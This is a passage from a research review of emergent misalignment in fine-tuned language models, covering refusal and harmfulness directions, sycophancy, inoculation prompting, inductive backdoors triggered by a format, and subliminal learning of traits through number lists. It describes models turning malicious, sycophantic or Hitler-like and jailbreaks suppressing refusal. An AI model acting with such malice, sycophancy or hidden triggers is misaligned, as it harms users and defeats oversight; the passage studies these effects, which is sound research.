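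A reader commented that answering "No" is not a true refusal, because a model that refuses doesn't answer at all. Zhao and colleagues accept that the refusal direction may mostly produce refusal words. If so, it might favour "No" regardless of the model's judgement, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. The harmfulness result is harder to explain this way, because the harmfulness direction moved the answer away from "No". If it were just another refusal direction, it should have moved the answer towards "No".

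The model probably represents a request as harmful first, and this representation then leads to refusal. If so, harmfulness and refusal would move together even though they are separate variables, without needing a common cause. Strengthening the harmfulness representation should increase refusal, but strengthening refusal need not change the harmfulness representation. Some jailbreaks interrupt this link, suppressing refusal while the model's internal harmfulness signal stays high.

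Zhao and colleagues suggest that this might help explain emergent misalignment. They found that harmfulness directions vary across kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so fine-tuning that weakens refusal in one area could weaken it everywhere. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise found that kinds of harm share a structured space without reducing to one direction. Weaker refusal would explain why a model complies with more harmful requests, but not why it suggests poison to someone who has only complained about their husband.

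### Several kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether sycophancy is one trait or several. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5), from genuine agreement with a true claim and from excessive praise. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

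In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. A researcher who examined only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has one agreement feature or two unrelated ones, depending on the layer.

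Steering also seemed to separate the behaviours. Across three models, each vector changed its target behaviour about 7 to 37 times as much as the next most affected one. These effects persisted when the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the steering vector. The separation of praise from sycophantic agreement is convincing because both started near zero, so either could have risen when the researchers steered the other.

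The result for the two kinds of agreement is weaker because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A single direction controlling all agreement would therefore produce the same changes that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. Pushing it up would raise only agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum, and pushing it down would mainly lower agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones was already near zero.

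The test on harder questions, adapted from TruthfulQA, is more informative because both behaviours could move either way. The unsteered model went along with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of its answers and correctly agreed with a true claim (genuine agreement) in 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. Relative to their starting levels, those are drops of 9% and 3%, a much smaller contrast than in percentage points. Steering against genuine agreement lowered it by 16% of its starting level and sycophantic agreement by 0.4%, so the two seem at least partly separate.

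Such clean separation counts against a shared cause that both traits always depend on. It doesn't rule out a common influence earlier in the network, and a broader vector can still move several kinds of sycophancy together. *The Geometry of Yes* cites work on emotion vectors in which suppressing positive emotions made a model less sycophantic but also harsher. Warmth could influence both traits, even if another vector can change praise alone. A malicious persona could likewise raise deception and cruelty together in a fine-tuned model, even though a researcher can steer each separately.

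Two traits can also share most of their mechanisms in one model and have mostly separate ones in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In a Gemma model, the steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In a Llama model, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, while the facts vector changed it by only 19.

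In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. This need not conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, because Noël studied only one of the kinds of sycophancy they separated, in which a model abandons a known fact when the user disagrees. One matrix can also write along many directions, so two behaviours that depend on it can depend on different variables.

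Training can also join traits that a model keeps apart. *HARC* (2026) deliberately couples the harmfulness and refusal directions through fine-tuning, which makes it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning might create similar links by accident, so two traits that separate cleanly in the original model could still move together after training.

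## Fine-tuning experiments that vary what the data means

Researchers can also test the two explanations by keeping the insecure code the same but changing the reason for it. An innocent reason should make little difference if malice spreads through accidental overlap, but a large difference if it spreads through a representation of the author's intent.

A new reason also changes which features are active and how much the model has to learn, which weakens the test. Training raises the score of each token in an answer by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose the token that opens a security hole has a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary request and 0.8 after a request for insecure code. The initial push is then 0.9 after the ordinary request and 0.2 after the request for insecure code, which is 4.5 times weaker. This smaller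 push along the insecure-code direction would shrink gradient spillover even if the spillover were accidental.

### Insecure code for a security class

In the original study by Betley and colleagues, models did not become broadly misaligned when users had asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley's team hypothesized that this purpose gave the model an explanation for the code other than a malicious assistant.

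Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o. Across seven training runs, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put each question inside a prompt about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o with the same kind of prompt. One GPT-4.1 model answered a question about gender roles by writing that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the classroom prompt.

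The innocent reason therefore confined the misalignment in GPT-4.1 to one context but did not remove it. This is hard to explain with a simple account based on intent, because a model that treated the requests as innocent would have had no malice to learn. Perhaps GPT-4.1 did not fully treat them as innocent, since people with bad purposes also claim legitimate ones.

The control failed in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Nadaf trained on the same code with and without the educational reason. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more without the reason, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both versions. After 375 steps, the models trained without the reason gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained with it 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are low and somewhat noisy, but they give no sign that the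 educational reason reduced misalignment.

Changes to the training data that leave the author's intent alone can also have large effects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of training data but changed its format. For example, they turned an answer that professed a love of out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returned the same sentence. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

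In a cleaner version of the control, users would ask for insecure code equally explicitly in both datasets, but for a class in one and to sabotage a customer in the other. Before training, the researchers could check that the code is equally predictable to the model in both datasets. If the sabotage version still caused much more misalignment, the difference would be hard to attribute to the code or to how much the model had to learn.

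### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups published a method called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. When the researchers test the model without the instruction, the behaviour is much weaker than after ordinary training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The same method reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", they still learned to write such code but rarely became broadly misaligned. The instruction also reduced misalignment from training on data about cheating on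 tasks and about unpopular tastes in art and music.

Inoculation can separate traits that share no concept, such as Spanish and capital letters, which went together only because the data paired them. Its success with emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence for a shared concept. Looking at which prompts work is more informative.

For insecure code, Tan and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model its code often had a subtle error but that it was otherwise helpful, honest and harmless. This worked too, but a similar prompt that did not mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. The result with the prompt about errors fits either explanation, since that prompt makes the insecure code more predictable and leaves the model less to learn. The prompt about malice does not mention code, so if it works by making the code less surprising, as Tan and colleagues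 suggest, the model must already connect malice with writing such code.

They also found that a prompt can reduce the spread of a trait through an association the model has just learned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when its instructions included "You are Bob" and in capitals when they included "You are Alice". In a second round of training, "You are Bob" reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

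Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on cheating in programming tasks, false correlations in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. Unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. The prompts that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. But in one model, the prompts helped even though none had drawn out any cheating beforehand. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective against sycophancy than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

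A trained adapter can take the place of a written explanation. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on harmful answers to general chat questions and froze it. They attached it to a model while training that model on harmful advice about extreme sports, then removed it. The model ended up less misaligned than after ordinary training. Attaching such an adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, much as steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent lowered its loss on bad advice. Malice learned from one set of texts can help a model predict bad behaviour in another, as we would expect if traits move together because they share concepts. A general good–bad direction could have a similar effect, and might explain why a prompt about malice helps with data about recorder solos.

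### Prompts that become triggers

An inoculated model may simply have learned to misbehave when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed text in the training examples can become such a cue, regardless of its meaning. They repeated several of the experiments with weaker models. For insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment, while the prompt that described general misalignment did not. The reduction disappeared when they used many rephrasings of the working prompt instead of a single fixed version.

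If the prompt's meaning were responsible, the rephrasings should have worked about as well. This result conflicts with Tan and colleagues' failed placebo. Riché and Warncke trained only one model for each result, so some results may be due to chance, but they found similar effects in other settings. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from the mismatch between training and testing, and that the size of this part varies a lot between settings.

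Dubiński and colleagues found the cues in GPT-4.1. They trained it on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions produced misaligned answers, but had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could make it misaligned. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word as the cue, models often still misbehaved when the instruction was negated. They had learned to respond to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence containing it.

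The inoculation experiments are therefore weaker evidence about intent than they first seemed. They don't favour simple overlap either, because the formula for gradient spillover describes how a push along one direction affects another, but not which conversations the push occurs in.

### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could in principle teach a model to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues tried to produce such a model by mixing the bad advice with good advice on other subjects, but this did not work. They then penalised the model for changing its behaviour outside medicine, using a loss of the form

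$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty produced the narrow solution, so a model can learn to give bad advice without becoming malicious. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also separated the two by blocking persona latents. It is still unclear why ordinary training keeps them together.

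Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution lowered the training loss more than the other solution did for a weight change of the same size, and that perturbing it did less damage. It also changed the model's predictions on pre-training text more, as one would expect if it used something the model already relied on for much ordinary text.

Accidental overlap would give the general solution little advantage. Suppose the direction for bad advice has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for malice. A push perpendicular to malice can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.2^2} \approx 0.98$ with the direction for bad advice, so avoiding malice would take a push only about 2% larger. A bigger gap in efficiency would suggest that malice itself helps the model predict the bad advice.

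But the penalty may have put the narrow solution at a disadvantage. It discourages every change outside medicine, including harmless ones such as a shift in tone, and Riché and colleagues criticise this kind of penalty for limiting generalisation indiscriminately. Some of the gap could come from having to keep everything else the same. To measure how much, researchers could train a model to give good medical advice in an unusual style, with and without the penalty. If confining the style to medicine produced an equally large gap, the preference for general solutions would have little to do with malice.

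Soligo also acknowledges that the three measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that the team had not tested whether they predict how a model will generalise. The team also ran no pre-training experiments. Askin and colleagues ran some in their artificial language, where they could vary how many examples of the "misaligned" answers the model saw before it learned to avoid them. With more of these examples, later fine-tuning on the hardest task spread further, rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the change on the task itself. This fits the idea that fine-tuning generalises through whatever pre-training has made available, at least for a task that is hard to learn.

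A solution can also look narrow on the usual tests when it isn't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data. A similar test would show whether Soligo's narrow models are harmless outside medicine.

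### Harmless facts about one man

The experiments described so far usually used data that contained something bad, and the harm could have spread from that. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues used harmless facts instead. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset of 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format.

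GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but it acted like Hitler when a question asked for the distinctive format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models this way, 31% of answers to a question about the model's name contained "Hitler", and 11% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

Accidental overlap is a poor explanation for this. Training on a fondness for Wagner may have some small side effect on a model's other traits, but the side effects of 90 unrelated facts should point in different directions and mostly cancel. These facts all describe Hitler. The links between them could have started as overlap, since his biographies mention many of them together. But getting from those facts to hateful answers about something else seems to require a shared variable, a representation of Hitler that connects the two.

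The model may not be adopting a character, however. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?". Someone playing Hitler would not usually think that everyone else was Hitler too. The researchers conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context and has no coherent Hitler persona. This is more like the version of Claude that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge, with one concept too active everywhere. A version trained with the distinctive format showed the same confusion when that format was present.

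Graham and colleagues found a related problem in a model trained on insecure code. They asked it to describe itself 20 times, and its answers fell into five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. To measure this across 175 questions, they had a judge model sort the 20 answers to each into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the incoherence is

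$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. Leading chat models averaged about 1.06. Narrow fine-tuning raised $H$ by between 0.10 and 0.85, and the larger figure multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3.

This is evidence against a single, stable harmful persona, but part of the effect may come from general damage to the model's abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 points. In models trained on politically slanted economics answers, adding harmless data restored coherence to its original level, so a lack of variety in the training data may be part of the problem.

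### What shapes the spread

To find a better-aligned solution without adding a penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each training step. They looked for runs that learned the data at least as well but stayed better aligned. On 24 questions about harmful subjects, the best such run scored almost 16 points higher for harmlessness on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions, the largest advantage was about 2 points, so most of the apparent difference was noise.

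This agrees with Soligo's finding that training converges on the general solution unless something prevents it. But the search was limited, because all the runs used the same data and may have converged on essentially the same solution.

The data also included real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Each question was paired with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Training on the unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but even the popular answers caused some. The people who wrote the popular answers presumably meant to help, so neither malicious intent nor overlap with bad chemistry is a natural explanation. Forgetting is a more likely cause, and it may also explain why training on secure code made Gemma-2 2B misaligned. Researchers need to subtract this background misalignment before attributing the rest to a persona or a leak.

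Forgetting would also explain their finding that questions the pre-trained model answered more harmfully, before any safety training, tended to get more harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning. The correlation averaged only about 0.3, so most of the variation between questions must have other causes.

Some of the effect of fine-tuning depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning. They could largely reconstruct the shift on each test question from 128 directions in which the training questions had shifted, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 between the reconstructed and actual shifts. Li and colleagues found a matching pattern in behaviour. They measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers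 for malice. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of models and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise and makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual prompts.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence against an evil persona. When they instead told the original models to be evil, distance had no consistent effect, and the average correlation was −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. In OLMo, an open model, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was +0.69 with the instruction and −0.84 after fine-tuning. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that a persona must apply equally everywhere. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas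 fine-tuning may bring out a persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar, which they call conditional personas.

A stronger objection is that different kinds of bad data may not all lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, and that removing one dataset's direction could restore alignment in a model trained on another. In OLMo, Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. If a shared concept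 is responsible for misalignment in both the medical and insecure-code models, a single direction cannot capture it.

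## Comparing separately trained networks

Even if every kind of bad data produced the same misalignment direction, the cause could still be a chance overlap between directions in the original model. Researchers usually compare fine-tunes of a single model, which all inherit its overlaps. Suppose that in one pre-trained network, the directions for bad advice and malice have a cosine of 0.2 by chance. Ten fine-tunes of that network on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport might all turn malicious in much the same way because of that one overlap. Ten networks pre-trained from different random weights would be unlikely to all have the same overlap by chance.

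### Fine-tunes of one model

Soligo and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind using Qwen2.5-14B. They computed a trait direction for misalignment, as the usual difference between averages, in a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Adding this direction to the original chat model caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned. They also tested a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and its misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5% when they removed a misalignment direction found in a medical-advice model.

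They then trained a LoRA of rank 1, which writes to the residual stream along a single vector. This was enough to make the model broadly misaligned, but the vector's cosine similarity with the averaged direction was only 0.04. Both vectors may contain the direction that matters, along with much that is irrelevant. If each had a cosine of 0.2 with that direction and they had nothing else in common, their cosine with each other would be $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Removing the averaged direction from the LoRA's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so even this small overlap matters. Later layers may also turn the two vectors into similar changes. The changes they caused further on in the network reached a cosine of 0.42, well above the figure for random vectors.

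Comparing the directions of two vectors at one layer can miss a convergence that appears later. But both vectors pass through later layers that came from the same pre-training, so the convergence doesn't show whether those layers link bad advice to malice through a shared concept or by accident.

A 2025 workshop paper, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, compares weights instead of activations. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions, within a shared low-dimensional subspace. Combining the weight changes from two tasks, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, into a mixture $(1-t)\Delta_1 + t\Delta_2$ also made the model harmful.

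Comparing weight changes only makes sense between fine-tunes of the same model. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges a network's weight matrices but leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two separately pre-trained networks could therefore work the same way yet have weights that look unrelated. Even between fine-tunes of one model, similar weight changes may not be specific to harm. Nadaf found that the first step of training on harmless chat overlapped with the direction for misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

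Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components among the attention heads of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each fine-tune, they inserted the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this turned the activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they ranked this way, three were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three lists of five heads chosen independently at random would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

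They then restored each model's five heads, replacing their outputs with those from the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
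| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, they had on average 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts, and the example answers behind the rankings all came from the medical model, which could have made the three fine-tuned models look more alike.

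The overlap between the lists makes it unlikely that the heads resulted from a quirk of one fine-tuning run, such as the random starting values of its LoRA. But all three fine-tunes started from Qwen2.5-3B, which already had these heads. If one of them happened to connect bad advice with malice before fine-tuning, all three fine-tunes could have used that connection.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves side effects unrelated to malice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random web text. The difference revealed the subject of the training data even on this unrelated text. When the researchers used the difference to steer a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista, it wrote about high-growth stocks. They suspect overfitting, and mixing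 unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect. Fine-tuned models may therefore look similar internally partly because each overfit to one kind of advice. Repeating the comparisons on models trained with mixed data would show how much of the convergence remains.

### Emergent misalignment in different model families

Separately pre-trained models provide better evidence. Emergent misalignment has appeared in GPT, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, and researchers found similar persona latents in several of them, so an accident in one network can't explain these similarities.

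But the effect is less regular than this list suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models from four families, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and found misalignment that was consistent across several fine-tuning seeds in only two. Changing the seed changes the fine-tuning run but not the pre-trained network. Larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.90 after medical fine-tuning), which is another hint against crowding. But among the Gemma models that Minegishi and colleagues tested, the largest gave the fewest misaligned answers.

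A single misalignment rate also can't show whether the same traits move together in each model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. Accidental overlap would produce different profiles, but so would differences in the datasets or in the models' earlier safety training. A more revealing test would compare the profiles of networks that are trained on the same dataset and differ only in their starting weights.

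### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, by contrast, works mainly when the "teacher" and "student" start as the same model, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). In the standard experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, researchers tell the teacher to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any list that contains anything else, then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

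The link between owls and lists of numbers is the clearest candidate for a link between traits without shared meaning, because the two have no obvious concept in common and the link mostly does not carry over to other models.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the common start matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and one small training step on the trait changes the teacher's weights by $d$. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight. The student then takes a step to match those outputs. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, the student's weights change by

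$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's step changed the outputs at all, the student moves at least partly in the same direction, which also lowers its loss on the trait. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, so $d \cdot \Delta$ can be negative.

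*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this result is local. It covers the student's first step near the shared starting point but does not guarantee that later steps continue in the teacher's direction. A teacher that has moved further from that point sends a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version without language. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that nobody trains. The student sees only random noise and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. The digit outputs and the extra outputs are connected only through shared hidden layers. In these experiments, the transfer happened only when the teacher and student started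 from the same weights, as the theorem would suggest.

### Entangled tokens

The theorem doesn't identify what in the numbers carries the preference. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "entangled" tokens carry it. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions to represent them, so the output vectors of different tokens must overlap. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher that loves owls will write "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often will also become more likely to say "owl". This is the overloading explanation applied to a model's vocabulary.

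They tested it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any fine-tuning. Telling the model to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, and for most animals, the entangled numbers were unusually common in lists from teachers that preferred that animal. But when they blocked low-probability tokens in GPT-4.1 nano, transfer of the owl preference fell only from 60% to about 28%, so low-probability entangled tokens can't fully explain the transfer.

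Later tests weakened the account further. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning in students trained without the entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to a few positions in the lists where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured how well the similarity between output vectors predicted a number's effect on a model's favourite animal. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In two small Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, prompting the model to love an animal made some numbers more likely, but those numbers were no better than others at making the model favour that animal. The study only prompted the models, so its results don't show what happens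 during fine-tuning.

### An arbitrary link to a meaningful vector

Blank and colleagues offer a more successful explanation. They computed a steering vector by measuring the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student hardly acquired the preference. Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but did not gain a recognisable trait.

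On this account, the owl vector makes the model talk about owls and also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. The student strengthens the vector because this helps to predict the numbers, and its preference for owls grows as a result. Vectors from one model rarely helped to predict another model's numbers. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

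Subliminal learning therefore doesn't fully fit either explanation. Both the numbers and the preference depend on one internal variable, as the shared-concept explanation requires, but the variable's connection to the numbers seems arbitrary. Emergent misalignment could in principle work the same way. A malice vector might happen to make insecure code more likely in one network, and training on such code would then strengthen malice even if the code were no evidence of its author's character. Retraining from other starting weights could rule this out, but finding a persona variable that controls both traits would not.

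In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the connection is arbitrary by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the preference passed through meaningful connections, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. They don't claim that noise alone carries the preference in an ordinary model, and the noise might have helped in another way, such as by making the teacher's instruction affect the numbers more.

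The signal's effect on the student still depends on meaning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used teachers with 30 different favourite colours and measured how each student's preference for every colour changed. They did the same for cities and animals. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". Across all their experiments, some other preference rose more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases, and it often belonged to the same group, such as the reds.

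They also compared five separately pre-trained models, using a teacher and student from the same model each time. After they subtracted the average effect of each teacher and each answer, the pattern of transfer between groups was similar across models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. How the numbers produce the preference may be specific to each model, but the preferences that then rise together are partly the same in all five. Links based on meaning would produce this similarity, but colours that occur in similar texts would also produce it.

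When students trained on lists of numbers, three measures based on entangled numbers predicted these side effects poorly (correlations of −0.13 to 0.28). Adding the teacher's vector directly to the student's activations predicted them much better (0.35 to 0.80).

Hadley and Gultepe expected that similar animals, such as lions and tigers, would not necessarily produce similar numbers, but Zhao and Zhong found that teachers with similar preferences tend to change the numbers in similar ways. The connection between preferences and numbers could still be arbitrary, because if the vectors for red and crimson are close together, even a random linear map from vectors to numbers will give them similar effects.

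### How far the link crosses models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the effect of shared starting weights from the effects of other things two models may share. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their pre-training data, or in both. For each combination, they trained many students on a teacher's numbers with various settings and compared them with control students. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those successful students.

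| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is far weaker without them. It is also much weaker when models share starting weights but are trained on the same data in a different order, so much of the link between models must depend on the course of pre-training. In OLMo models, the median gain was 9.6 points within one model and 2.1 to 3.4 points between models that differed in starting weights, training text or both. These medians exclude the unsuccessful students, so they overstate the typical effect.

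Traits transferred between different models more easily when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Transfer then worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text mentioned no animals, but the probabilities included those for the animals' names. When the names were removed from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained within a single model. Transfer between different models therefore depended mostly on the part of the signal that had a meaning.

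Transfer also depends on the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended heavily on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in fine-tuning, but in only 0.9% when the instructions used the name Qwen instead of ChatGPT. A failed transfer between two models may therefore reflect a poor choice of settings.

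### The decisive experiment

A similar experiment on emergent misalignment would start with networks of several widths, with several networks at each width pre-trained on the same text from different random weights. Researchers would fine-tune every network on the same bad advice, repeat each fine-tune a few times, and stop when the networks had learned the advice equally well. They would then measure many traits separately, as Domingues and colleagues do, and check which ones had moved together.

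Suppose the changes in the traits have one component that is the same in every network, with variance $C$ across traits, another that is peculiar to each network, with variance $N$, and a third that varies between fine-tuning runs, with variance $E$. If the components are independent, the correlations between two trait profiles are

$$r_{\text{same}} = \frac{C+N}{C+N+E}, \qquad r_{\text{different}} = \frac{C}{C+N+E},$$

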